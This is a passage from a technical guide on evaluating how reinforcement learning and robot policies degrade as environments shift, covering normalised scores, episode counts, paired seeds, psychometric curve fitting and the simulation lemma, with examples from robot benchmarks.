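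Partial progress is also worth recording. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on 120 simulated tasks and gave credit for steps such as grasping the right object. On the complex tasks, the best policy succeeded in only 13.5% of episodes but had an average score of 0.44 out of 1. Since a successful episode scores 1, the failed ones must have averaged about 0.35. Yang and colleagues conclude that such policies often partly understand the task and fail in its final stages. The average alone doesn't establish this, because some failed episodes could have nearly succeeded while others achieved nothing. *RoboLab* also logs events such as grasping the wrong object, which can happen even in a successful episode. In one example, the robot completed its task but also put an orange in the bin by mistake.

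Two agents can also succeed equally often by different means. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) uses a small kitchen game in which soup is ready after a fixed time that the agent cannot see. An agent can try the oven at every step until it opens, or wait about as long as the soup takes and then try it. Both earn the full reward, but only the agent that waits has learned the cooking time. The researchers therefore recorded when each agent began its final unbroken run of attempts to open the oven. If an evaluator lengthened the cooking time along a path, the agent that tries the oven constantly would still succeed, so its flat success curve would not show that it can tell time.

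### Agreement with actions at an endpoint

The return can fall because the agent chooses different actions, or because the same actions now have worse results. To separate these causes, the evaluator can save states from episodes in A, render each one in both A and M(α), and run the policy on both images. The agreement at α is the share of saved states in which the policy's most probable action is the same for both images. For continuous actions, such as wheel speeds, the evaluator can use the average difference between the two actions instead. The robot doesn't carry out the actions, so early errors cannot affect later comparisons. If the policy has a memory, the evaluator has to replay the whole sequence of images.

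Suppose only the grip of the floor changes and the robot can't sense it directly. A policy without memory then has 100% agreement, and any fall in return must come from what happens after the robot acts. If instead the light dims and agreement drops from 98% to 60%, the darker image is changing the robot's choices. For an agent trained at both ends, the evaluator can also compute agreement with its actions in B to see whether it switches from one routine to the other.

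An agent can act differently in two environments without making a mistake. A robot may pass a table equally well on the left or the right, and it should brake earlier on a slippery floor. Checking whether its actions agree can therefore help explain a fall in return, but is a poor substitute for measuring return.

### Allowing for difficulty

To allow for environments that get harder along the path, the evaluator can use the reference score to compute a normalised score,

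S(α) = [J(α) − J_random(α)] / [J_reference(α) − J_random(α)],

where J_random is the expected return of a policy that acts at random and J_reference is the reference score. S is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for one that matches the reference.

For example, suppose a path lengthens a wall until the shortest route to the cup has grown from 20 steps to 80. Delivering the cup at step T earns a return of 0.99ᵀ, and the robot always takes a route 10% longer than the shortest one. With some plausible values for the random policy, the results are:

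| Path position | Shortest route | Robot's return | Random policy | Reference score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 40 steps | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 80 steps | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The robot's return nearly halves, although it navigates just as well throughout. The normalised score falls only slightly, because 10% of a longer route is more steps. Normalisation works only if the evaluator remeasures both baselines at each path position. If the evaluator reused the baselines from α = 0, the last score would be 0.47, and the robot would appear to have lost half its ability.

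The choice of reference affects S. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a graph algorithm to compute the best possible return in each maze. Some of its test mazes have no solution, so even a perfect agent would average less than full marks. For a robot with one camera, a planner that knows the whole layout sets an unfairly high standard. A specialist agent with the same camera, trained at that path position, is a fairer comparison, but it requires a training run at every step. If the specialist learned poorly, S can exceed 1.

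The ratio also becomes unreliable when the reference is barely better than chance. If the two baselines differ by 0.1, an error of 0.05 in J(α) moves S by 0.5. In that case, it is better to report the raw returns instead of S.

A low S can also fail to distinguish unhelpful behaviour from harmful behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparison with the optimum cannot separate the two, and propose another reference value, the return if nobody deploys an agent. Suppose a robot earns 1 for delivering the cup and loses 1 for each dish it breaks. A random policy averages −0.6, the reference 0.9 and the robot −0.1. The robot's normalised score of 0.33 suggests modest competence, but leaving it switched off would have given a higher return of 0.

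### When the optimal policy is known

In most environments nobody knows the optimal policy, so the reference score is an estimate. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by choosing the optimal policy first and building the task around it. A state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and so is an action. A fixed, randomly generated neural network gives the optimal action a* for every state, and the reward depends on how close the agent's action a comes to it. With N numbers in each action, the closeness is

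c = 1 − (|a₁ − a₁*| + … + |a_N − a_N*|)/N,

and the reward for the step is max(0, 4(c − 0.75)). The threshold is 0.75 because an agent can reach that average by always choosing 0.5 for every number, whatever the state.

The optimal policy therefore earns 1 at every step. Regret, the shortfall from the optimal return, is 1 minus the reward for a single step and 100 minus the return for a 100-step episode. An agent whose actions are off by 0.1 on average has c = 0.9, earns 0.6 and has a regret of 0.4. Agents that are off by 0.3 and by 0.6 both earn 0, so Pleiss and colleagues use c for their final tests.

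They trained agents with three standard algorithms on states inside the unit cube, then tested them on 50,000 states in the cube and in five shells around it, each further from the training states. Across all experiments, performance fell by an average of 1.38% in the nearest shell and 5.10% in the farthest. But for an agent with c = 0.95 inside the cube, a 5.1% loss is about a quarter of its lead over the policy that always chooses 0.5. The test scored single decisions, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over an episode.

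Agents that performed better inside the cube tended to lose more performance outside it. This may be partly because an agent that has learned nothing has little performance to lose. Pleiss and colleagues also caution that far outside the cube the optimal actions may cluster at the limits of their range, where an agent with clipped actions could match them only because of the clipping. Their environments leave out bottlenecks and sudden changes in dynamics, so they are better suited to checking a measurement procedure than to predicting how a robot will perform in a workshop.

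### How many episodes each step needs

If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of n independent episodes, the standard error of that proportion is √[p(1 − p)/n], and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 50% success the intervals are:

| Episodes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |

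Halving the interval takes four times as many episodes. Yang and colleagues ran only 10 episodes per task, so they treat their single-task results as coarse indicators. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that uses 50 episodes on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. These sample sizes are enough to detect a large fall in performance, but not to distinguish neighbouring points where performance changes gradually.

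The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%. For 20 successes in 20 attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts the lower end of the 95% interval at 83.2%. An evaluator who sees a perfect score in the kitchen should use an exact interval instead.

Telling two steps apart takes more episodes than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

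n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent episodes at each step. For 50% and 45% this is about 1,560. A path with 11 steps would take roughly 17,000 episodes, or more than 570 hours at two minutes each. This is feasible in many simulators but rarely on a real robot. A 10-point difference is much cheaper: *Physical AI* gives about 356 episodes per policy for telling 60% from 70%.

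Comparing all ten pairs of neighbouring steps at the 5% level would also produce an average of 0.5 false alarms if the true curve were flat. Lowering the level to 0.5% per comparison corrects for this but raises the requirement from 1,560 to about 2,650.

These calculations assume that episodes are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated industrial robot tasks, has robots do one job after another without resetting the scene, so each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. It concludes that statistical estimates must either count runs instead of jobs or allow for the dependence between jobs. For example, if outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.2, 20 runs of 20 jobs each contain about as much information as 400/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or 83, independent jobs.

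The order of testing also matters. If the evaluator runs every kitchen episode in the morning and every workshop episode in the afternoon, gripper wear could look like an effect of the environment. Testing the path positions in shuffled order prevents this.

Graded scores and early stopping can reduce the number of trials needed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a sequential test, which checks the evidence as trials come in and stops sooner when the difference between two policies is large. *Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential testing to graded measures of performance. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports a case in which a continuous score established a difference in 18 trials that would have taken 80 using only success and failure. The same tests could compare one policy at two positions on the path, but a difference in partial progress does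 not establish a difference in success. Stopping early also requires a confidence interval designed for it, because the ordinary interval assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance.

### Reusing random seeds

Using the same random seeds at every step, which keeps the starting positions equal, also makes comparisons cheaper. A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random draws, such as where the cup starts or how much the wheels slip. If the evaluator takes the difference in outcome between two path positions for each of n shared seeds, the variance of the average difference is

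Var(difference) = (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations at the two steps and ρ is the correlation between the paired outcomes. When the standard deviations are equal, this becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. Independent seeds would give 2σ²/n. A correlation of 0.8 therefore cuts the number of episodes needed to a fifth, from about 1,560 to 310 per step.

If success rates are 50% at one step and 45% at a later one, a correlation of 0.8 between outcomes means that about 90 in 100 starts have the same outcome at both steps. About 7 or 8 succeed only at the earlier step and 2 or 3 only at the later one. A correlation this high seems plausible for neighbouring steps, where an easy start probably stays easy, but less so for distant ones.

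Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the gain from pairing seeds in a simulated economy, comparing tax policies with and without a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered a standard measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, while the interval for independent runs, −0.097 to 0.018, included zero. These correlations don't carry over directly to a frozen policy, because each seed controlled training as well as testing.

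Pairing gains nothing when the correlation ρ between paired episodes is zero, and it does worse than independent seeds when ρ is negative. Correlation can be lost when two episodes diverge. If the robot slips at step 7 on concrete but not on tiles, and each slip uses up a random number, every later draw will differ between the two episodes. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies paired episodes in the training of language-model agents, describes a remedy that ties each draw to a particular event. For the robot, "slip at step 30 of episode 12" would get the same number in both environments. The paper also gives a counterexample to the claim that pairing always reduces variance, so it is worth estimating ρ from a small pilot before relying on pairing.

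### One agent or a training method

More episodes make the curve for one trained agent more precise. They don't reveal how much the curve would change if the engineers trained the agent again from a different random start. With K agents and n episodes for each, the variance of the average score is approximately

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn),

where τ is the standard deviation between agents' true scores and σ is the standard deviation between episodes of one agent.

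When success rates are near 50%, σ is about 50 percentage points. If τ is 10 points, testing one agent for 10,000 episodes estimates that agent's success rate with a standard error of 0.5 points, but estimates the training method's success rate with a standard error of about 10. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each reduces the latter error to 3.5 points, and increasing that to 1,000 episodes each reduces it only to 3.2.

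An owner about to put one robot into the workshop needs to test that robot over many episodes. A researcher claiming that a training method produces agents that depend on bright light needs to test several independently trained agents. Studies often use only a few. Pednekar and colleagues used four training runs per model, and Pleiss and colleagues used ten. The evaluator should plot each agent's curve as well as the average, because averaging can change a curve's shape.

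### Where to place the steps

An even grid, such as α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, is the safest start when the shape of the curve is unknown. With 100 episodes per step, it takes 1,100 episodes and will probably reveal any large fall or wide dip, but it can miss a dip that lies entirely between two steps.

The evaluator then adds steps where the curve bends or drops. If success is 92% at 0.3 and 41% at 0.4, testing 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.38 would show whether the drop is sudden. It is best to rerun 0.3 and 0.4 with fresh episodes too, because the evaluator chose that interval for its large measured drop, and some of that drop may be luck.

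One could instead search by halving. If the agent succeeds at 0 and fails at 1, one would test 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and so on. Ten tests locate a single crossing between success and failure to within a thousandth of the path, provided each test has enough episodes to tell the two apart correctly. But if the agent fails, recovers and fails again along the path, the search will find one crossing and give no sign of the others.

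Perception researchers refine this idea with adaptive methods, which use each answer to choose the next stimulus. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) compared five adaptive methods with a fixed grid on simulated human observers. When performance rose steadily with stimulus strength, the two best adaptive methods were 11 times as accurate as the grid after 60 trials. The grid was at a disadvantage because it spread its trials over nine levels covering a 3,000-fold range. Most paths between environments are narrower, so adaptive methods would probably gain less on them.

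### Fitting a psychometric function

The same field offers a standard way to summarize a curve. A psychometric function gives the probability of a correct answer at each stimulus strength, and *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* sets out the usual form with four parameters. Adapted to success that falls along a path, it can be written as

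p(α) = g + (1 − g − ℓ) / (1 + e^((α − m)/w)).

The threshold m is the path position where success is halfway between its upper and lower levels. The width w sets how sharply success falls, with a steepness of (1 − g − ℓ)/(4w) at the threshold. The guess rate g is the success rate that remains when the stimulus no longer helps, and the lapse rate ℓ is the failure rate in the easiest conditions. If the robot succeeds in 95% of kitchen episodes and 20% of workshop episodes, then ℓ is about 0.05 and g about 0.20. With m = 0.4 and w = 0.05, success drops from 86% at α = 0.3 to 29% at α = 0.5.

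Four numbers make agents easier to compare. For instance, two robots may have the same threshold for light while one fails much more abruptly. The form can also fit reinforcement learning agents well. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026), agents judged which way a field of dots was moving as the share of dots moving together varied. A logistic curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation in their accuracy.

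A good fit still requires good data at the easy end. Adaptive methods usually leave the upper plateau unmeasured, and *Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that estimates of the lapse rate ℓ and the slope then affect each other. If the evaluator sets ℓ to 0 but the robot drops 5% of cups for unrelated reasons, those failures may make the fitted curve too shallow.

How the evaluator treats incomplete episodes also affects the fit. In a *Chronocooked* task where agents classify an interval as short or long, Pednekar and colleagues excluded episodes with no delivery but kept those with a delivery to the wrong counter. This is sensible for studying choices. But if failures to deliver became more common along a path, a curve fitted only to completed episodes would not show that the agent was becoming less able to finish the task. The evaluator should therefore report the number of episodes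 without a delivery beside the curve.

A psychometric function is most misleading when the true curve both falls and rises. Suppose a robot trained at both ends succeeds in 95%, 90%, 40%, 90% and 95% of episodes at five evenly spaced positions. Of all the curves that never rise, the one with the smallest squared error passes through 95%, 90%, 75%, 75% and 75%. It shows a lasting decline instead of a dip in the middle, and underestimates success in the workshop, the last position, by 20 points. A psychometric fit would make the same mistake and also produce a precise-looking threshold.

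Chopin and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of depth perception, where performance can improve as the difference between the two eyes' images grows and then get worse again. When the fitted function could only rise, every method had a median threshold error above 4,000%, even with 120 trials. The errors could be this large because the thresholds covered a wide range, whereas an error in path position can never exceed 1. But the fixed grid failed as well as the adaptive methods, so spacing the tests evenly doesn't prevent the errors caused by a badly chosen function.

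Adding a parameter for the decline reduced the median error to below 5%. But with the fixed grid, fitting the more flexible function also produced a measurable threshold for more than half of the simulated observers who answered at random. An evaluator should therefore plot the raw points and their intervals before fitting anything.

### Performance over time

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, propose a protocol that follows performance over time instead of over path position. A trained agent runs normally for some number of episodes, and then the experimenter introduces a shift. A control run with the same random seeds continues without it. The effect of the shift is a difference in differences:

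(treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before).

In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, the two runs are identical before the shift, so the "before" terms cancel. This leaves the same kind of paired comparison as between path positions.

If the policy is frozen, carries no memory between episodes and stays in one shifted environment, its expected return is the same in every episode after the shift. A plot of return over time is a single step from J(0) to J(α), plus noise. Time matters if the policy keeps learning or the shift grows. Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary agents that have the same average return while conditions worsen, even though one holds steady and the others decline.

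Some of their experiments also vary the size of the shift. In a simulated power grid run by five agents, replacing one or two with agents trained in a different group had little effect, while replacing three sharply reduced performance. Plotting performance against the number replaced would give a short degradation curve. But the kind of replacement also mattered, since a single untrained agent reduced performance more than three agents trained in a different group.

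When the experimenter can't control the timing of a shift, the protocol fits a trend to past performance and forecasts the next 100 episodes with 99% prediction intervals. This is reasonable for a system already in use, whose future episodes nobody can observe yet. Forecasting would be a poor substitute for measurement along a path, because performance that changes gradually up to α = 0.4 may drop suddenly at 0.5, and the evaluator can run the agent at 0.5 to find out.

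## What the shape of the curve can and cannot show

Different causes can produce the same degradation curve. A flat curve may mean that the agent copes with the change, or that its camera never recorded it. To tell such explanations apart, the evaluator needs another measurement that would come out differently under each.

### Curves from one robot benchmark

*Beyond Binary Success* contains good recent examples of several shapes. It compares seven robot policies, each fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task, under three levels of changed lighting and three levels of changed camera position. At the most severe level, the light's intensity changed by up to 40%, along with its direction and colour. The camera moved by up to 12 centimetres and turned by up to 12 degrees. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

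| Policy, task and change | Normal | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3, flipping a switch, lighting | 85 | 85 | 85 | 83 | Flat |
| π0.5, flipping a switch, lighting | 79 | 63 | 35 | 11 | Steady decline |
| OpenVLA-OFT, flipping a switch, lighting | 50 | 43 | 0 | 0 | Sudden drop |
| π0.5, grasping a named part, camera | 80 | 63 | 55 | 55 | Fall, then level |
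| DP3, flipping a switch, camera | 85 | 63 | 41 | 25 | Steady decline |

The paper does not state how many episodes each figure is based on, leaving that detail to its released code, so differences of a few points should not carry much weight.

The last row looks like a steady decline only because the table spaces the levels evenly. The camera turns by 3, 6 and 12 degrees, so the final step is twice as large as each of the others. DP3 loses about 7 points per degree over each of the first two steps and less than 3 per degree over the last, so the curve levels off.

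The benchmark summarizes each curve by the area under it, which hides the curve's shape. On the switch task, a policy called ACT scored 63%, 60%, 49% and 11% as the camera moved, for an average height of 48.7%. The π0.5 lighting curve in the table has a similar average height, 47.7%, but most of ACT's drop came at the last step, while π0.5's score fell at every step.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. When *LIBERO-Plus* started the robot's arm in unfamiliar poses in 2025, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 31.9% of tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for a newer policy on the same kind of change. When the camera moved, however, that policy's success rate was only 60.9%, compared with 75.8% for the best of its competitors.

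### A flat curve

We would expect a flat curve if the policy does not depend on the changed feature. DP3, for example, receives a point cloud, a set of 3D positions on the surfaces around the robot, which contains little or no information about lighting. Its flat lighting curve therefore reflects its sensor more than what it learned. The same policy lost 60 of its 85 points when the camera moved.

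Equipment can also remove the change before it reaches the policy. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, the robot arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light, but automatic exposure had probably kept the dim images nearly as bright as the normal ones. The paper recommends locking the exposure at its training setting to test the policy itself. Comparing the recorded images at each position on the path is an easy way to notice the problem.

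The same experiment shows that a curve may look flat only because the measurement is imprecise. The 95% interval for the change in success ran from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 19. One of the four policies succeeded only twice in ten attempts in normal light, so it could not have lost more than 20 points. A policy that never succeeds has a flat curve for the same reason, and that is not evidence of robustness. In *Beyond Binary Success*, for example, no policy plugged in a charger, with or without changed lighting.

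Sometimes the changed feature matters to the agent, but another input makes up for its loss. Several policies in *LIBERO-Plus* lost only about 10 points when the lighting changed. When the researchers replaced the fixed camera's images with black frames but left the camera on the robot's wrist working, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. Blacking out both cameras reduced success almost to zero. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera lost 27 points to changed lighting, compared with 11 for the version with both cameras. An evaluator who suspects this kind of backup can test for it by disabling it and running the path again.

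A flat curve is a bad sign when the agent ought to follow the feature being varied. In *LIBERO-Plus*, rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by about 16 points, much less than moving the camera did, largely because the model was ignoring the instructions. Deleting the instruction left its success on one set of tasks largely unchanged. When the instruction named a different object, the model usually went for the old one, and its success fell almost to zero. The evaluator can expose this by changing the feature so that a different action becomes correct.

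Flat curves from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Yang and colleagues found that robot policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of simulated episodes under several lighting changes, including 500-fold changes in intensity. In a different simulator, a 40% change in intensity, combined with changes in direction and colour, cut π0.5's success on the switch task from 79% to 11%. The policies and tasks also differed, and the simulated cameras may have converted light into pixel values differently. A flat curve for one feature also doesn't predict the curve for another. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that lost 1.6 points to lighting changes and 78.8 to changes in camera pose.

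### A steady decline

Performance may decline steadily because the agent's choices get slightly worse with each step along the path. For instance, the cup-fetching robot might misjudge the cup's distance a little more often as the room dims.

Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this assumption. They modelled the performance lost when a policy trained at parameter value x runs at x′ as

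J(π_x, x) − J(π_x, x′) = θ|x − x′|,

where θ is a constant slope. They used the model to choose which environments to train on, in traffic problems and in simulated control tasks whose parameters ranged from a tenth of the default to ten times it. They acknowledged that the measured curve behind the assumption might not be strictly linear.

Cho and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that the curve is a straight line, because choosing training environments at random worked almost as well as choosing them with their linear model. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method gave an average score of 0.900 in the control tasks, and random choice gave 0.890. In the traffic problems, the scores were 0.767 and 0.759. The linear model may be good enough for choosing training environments, but with a positive θ it cannot represent a dip or a rise. It also covers only one parameter at a time, which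 they list as a limitation.

The environments may also be getting harder, which a reference score would reveal. A navigation experiment by Lian and Zhang (2023), in *A Transferability Metric Using Scene Similarity and Local Map Observation*, shows how difficulty and unfamiliarity can vary separately. They trained 17 agents in the same simulated scene from different random starting weights, then sent each one to 100 destinations in each of 12 scenes. They measured a scene's similarity to the training scene by comparing the robot's maps of nearby obstacles with the training scene's map, giving more weight to places the agent had often visited.

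As scenes became less similar to the training scene, average success fell and results varied more. One agent driving a real robot through 14 scenes showed the same pattern. Similarity therefore predicted average success fairly well, but not how a particular agent would do in a particular scene. One simulated scene was less similar to the training scene than another, yet agents succeeded about equally often in both. Lian and Zhang suggest that the more similar scene was harder because it had narrower passages. If an evaluator had arranged these scenes along a path by similarity alone, differences in difficulty would have changed the shape of the curve.

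A decline can also follow from how the evaluator defined the steps. *LIBERO-Plus* plots success against five difficulty levels, which it assigned by running four policies on every task. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, level 2 those that exactly three solved, and so on to level 5, which contains those that none solved. The average success of those four policies must therefore be 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the five levels. The levels are useful for sorting tasks, but the downward slope in the plot doesn't show what the policies depend on. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) avoids this problem by defining its five levels physically, for example by turning the camera between 2 and 25 degrees.

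### How averaging hides sudden failures

Suppose that the cup-fetching robot fails abruptly in every episode, but at a different light level depending on where the cup starts. From each start it always succeeds up to some failure point and always fails beyond it. If the failure points are spread evenly between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, the share of episodes that still succeed at α is

J(α) = (0.7 − α)/0.4 for α between 0.3 and 0.7.

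Average success falls in a straight line, from 100% at 0.3 to 75% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5, 25% at 0.6 and 0% at 0.7, although no single episode declines gradually. More generally, if the robot fails at every α beyond an episode's failure point, the curve shows the share of failure points that lie beyond each α. It is steepest where the failure points are closest together.

A second robot could have exactly the same curve without any such thresholds. At α = 0.5, every start might give it an even chance of success. The evaluator can tell the two robots apart by running each start several times. With ten runs per start at α = 0.5, the first robot would succeed either ten times or never, while the second would succeed between three and seven times from about 89% of its starts. An owner could prevent the first robot's failures by avoiding the starts that lead to them, but choosing different starts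 wouldn't make the second robot more reliable.

One accidental experiment suggests that real robots can resemble the second case. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, an operator ran the same policy twice on the same ten ball placements, ten minutes apart. The policy succeeded seven times in each round, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten placements, and chance alone would give 5.8 matches. Ten pairs are too few to be conclusive, and an operator placing a ball by hand never recreates a start exactly. But outcomes in normal and dim light matched for 29 of 40 pairs, where chance would give 23.6, so some placements were probably harder than others.

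Averaging can also hide changes in opposite directions. The mildest camera turn in *RoboCasa-Shift* left average success unchanged, but with the same starting state and random seed, it made one bowl-stacking episode fail and one pan-soaking episode succeed. An evaluator should count changes in both directions. Some changes may have little to do with the view, because in a long task even a tiny early difference can grow into a different outcome. Turning the camera by a hundredth of a degree would show how many episodes change for that reason alone.

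### A sudden drop

Evaluators usually take a sudden drop in return to mean that the policy switches to different behaviour at some threshold. If it does, agreement with its actions in A should drop at the same point on the path as the return.

The environment may instead have a threshold, like the narrowing doorway, in which case the reference score also drops. Other policies can serve as a rough reference. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the switch task fell from 43% under mild lighting changes to zero under moderate ones. Another policy that works from images, π0, still succeeded in 47% of episodes at the moderate level, so the task was still possible. But the drop could have been gradual between the two levels, which correspond to intensity changes of 10% and 25%.

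A drop can also come from small errors that add up over a long episode. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake rises from 0.1% to 1% per step. In a 200-step episode, the success rate falls from 82% to 13%, but in a 20-step episode it falls only from 98% to 82%. To check for this, the evaluator can start some episodes close to the goal. If the drop becomes much gentler, accumulated errors are a likely cause. If the policy instead changes its behaviour at a threshold, its actions will change there however short the episode is.

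Finally, the policy may keep behaving the same way after that behaviour has stopped being right. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case called actuator inversion, in which the same motor command has the opposite effect. Its benchmark includes only normal and inverted motors, but a path between them could set the strength of the motors' response to 1 − 2α, so that they work normally at α = 0, do nothing at α = 0.5 and run backwards at α = 1.

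Now suppose that the robot always commands a move of half the remaining distance to the cup. Its actual move is 1 − 2α times that, so after each step the remaining distance is multiplied by

1 − ½(1 − 2α) = 0.5 + α.

At α = 0.4, each step multiplies the robot's remaining distance to the cup by 0.9, so after 100 steps it has covered more than 99.99% of the distance. At α = 0.6, the factor is 1.1, and the robot moves further away with every step. Success therefore collapses around α = 0.5, although the policy gives the same command at every distance and agreement stays at 100%. A specialist trained at α = 0.6 would learn to reverse its commands and could still reach the cup. A reader could identify this cause from high agreement together with a good specialist score.

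### How steep a fall a small change allows

It would be useful to have a guarantee that a small change in the environment causes only a small change in performance. If a measured fall exceeded the guarantee, the evaluator would know that something else had changed. The standard result for changed dynamics is the simulation lemma. Suppose every reward is between 0 and R_max and depends only on the state, and that rewards and observations stay the same. Let δ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two environments give to any set of next states, under the same policy and from the same state. Then

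|ΔJ| ≤ γδR_max/(1 − γ)².

The proof is short. With the notation used earlier for mixing at every step, the difference between the expected returns in M(α) and A satisfies

v_α − v₀ = γP_α(v_α − v₀) + γ(P_α − P₀)v₀.

Every entry of v₀ lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so no entry of the last term exceeds γδR_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. Multiplying by P_α only averages entries. If D is the largest absolute value of any entry of v_α − v₀, then D ≤ γD + γδR_max/(1 − γ), and solving for D gives the bound.

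With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 99 R_max. The highest possible return is 100 R_max, so the lemma does not rule out that a change in the dynamics affecting one step in a hundred could eliminate almost all of the return. To guarantee that the return changes by at most 5 R_max, δ would have to be about 0.0005, or one step in 2,000.

A more careful count improves the bound somewhat. One can run the two environments side by side so that they differ with probability at most δ at each step. Until they first differ, their rewards are the same, and afterwards the difference in future return is at most R_max/(1 − γ). Averaging over when they first differ gives

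|ΔJ| ≤ γδR_max/[(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)].

With the same numbers, this bound is about 49.7 R_max. It cannot be tightened further without more assumptions, because the robot in the earlier example, which gets permanently stuck, loses exactly that much.

The lemma therefore does little to rule out a steep fall when episodes are long. It is more useful over short horizons. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, it limits the change to 0.9 R_max out of a possible 10 R_max. The lemma also assumes that the policy acts the same way in each state, which may not hold when the image changes. If the policy acts differently, δ also has to account for the changed actions and could be as large as 1.

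### Several steps

A curve may fall, level off and fall again. If the path consists of separate edits, this shape is expected when only some of them affect the behaviour. The evaluator can apply the edits in a different order to see whether each fall moves with its edit.

On a smooth path, several steps in the curve may mean that the agent loses its abilities one at a time. For example, the robot might earn a third of a point for each of three stages: finding the cup, grasping it and delivering it. If it loses the ability to deliver at α = 0.3 and to grasp at α = 0.6, its average return falls from 1 to 0.67 and then to 0.33. But the curve would look the same if the robot started scoring 0 from a third of the starting positions at 0.3 and from another third at 0.6. The scores of individual episodes distinguish these cases. Between 0.3 and 0.6, every episode would score 0.67 in the first case,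 while in the second, two thirds would score 1 and the rest 0.

Real policies fail at different stages. On a peg-in-hole task, *Beyond Binary Success* found that OpenVLA-OFT grasped the peg in 47% of attempts, lined it up in 19% and inserted it in 3%. π0.5 grasped it in 39% and never lined it up. A curve that counted only complete successes would lie close to zero for both policies, so any steps in performance would be visible only in the stage scores.

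π0.5 succeeded in 55% of grasping episodes at both the moderate and the severe camera change. The same starts may have succeeded both times because success from them does not depend on the view, or different starts may have succeeded each time. Comparing the outcomes start by start would show which happened. Chance can also produce a plateau like this, since with 100 episodes at each position the measurement error is as large as many of the differences between neighbouring points.

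### A dip between two trained endpoints

Suppose the engineers trained the robot in both the kitchen and the workshop, and it does well in both but badly in an environment halfway between them. It may have learned to recognize which room it is in and use a different routine in each. In a half-lit room with a moderately rough floor, it might choose the wrong routine or keep switching between the two. Or it may have a single strategy that works in both rooms but fails on images unlike any from its training.

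The evaluator can start by measuring agreement between the policy's actions in A and B. It will often be low for a robot with two routines and high for a robot with one strategy. The evaluator then renders the same saved states at α = 0.5. The results might look like this:

| | Same action in A and B | At α = 0.5, matches A or B | At α = 0.5, matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routines | 40% | 96% | 4% |
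| One strategy, unfamiliar images | 95% | 55% | 45% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the contrast to look for. In the halfway room, the robot with two routines still makes familiar choices, though often the wrong ones. The robot with one strategy often makes choices there that it would not make in either endpoint.

With continuous actions, the agent may also average its two behaviours. A robot that steers 30 degrees left around a bench in the kitchen and 30 degrees right in the workshop may steer straight into the bench when the room looks halfway between them. Benad and colleagues make the same point about actuator inversion, where averaging two incompatible ways of controlling a machine can produce incoherent behaviour. At α = 0.5, a histogram of steering angles would show one peak near zero if the robot averages, and peaks near −30 and +30 if it alternates.

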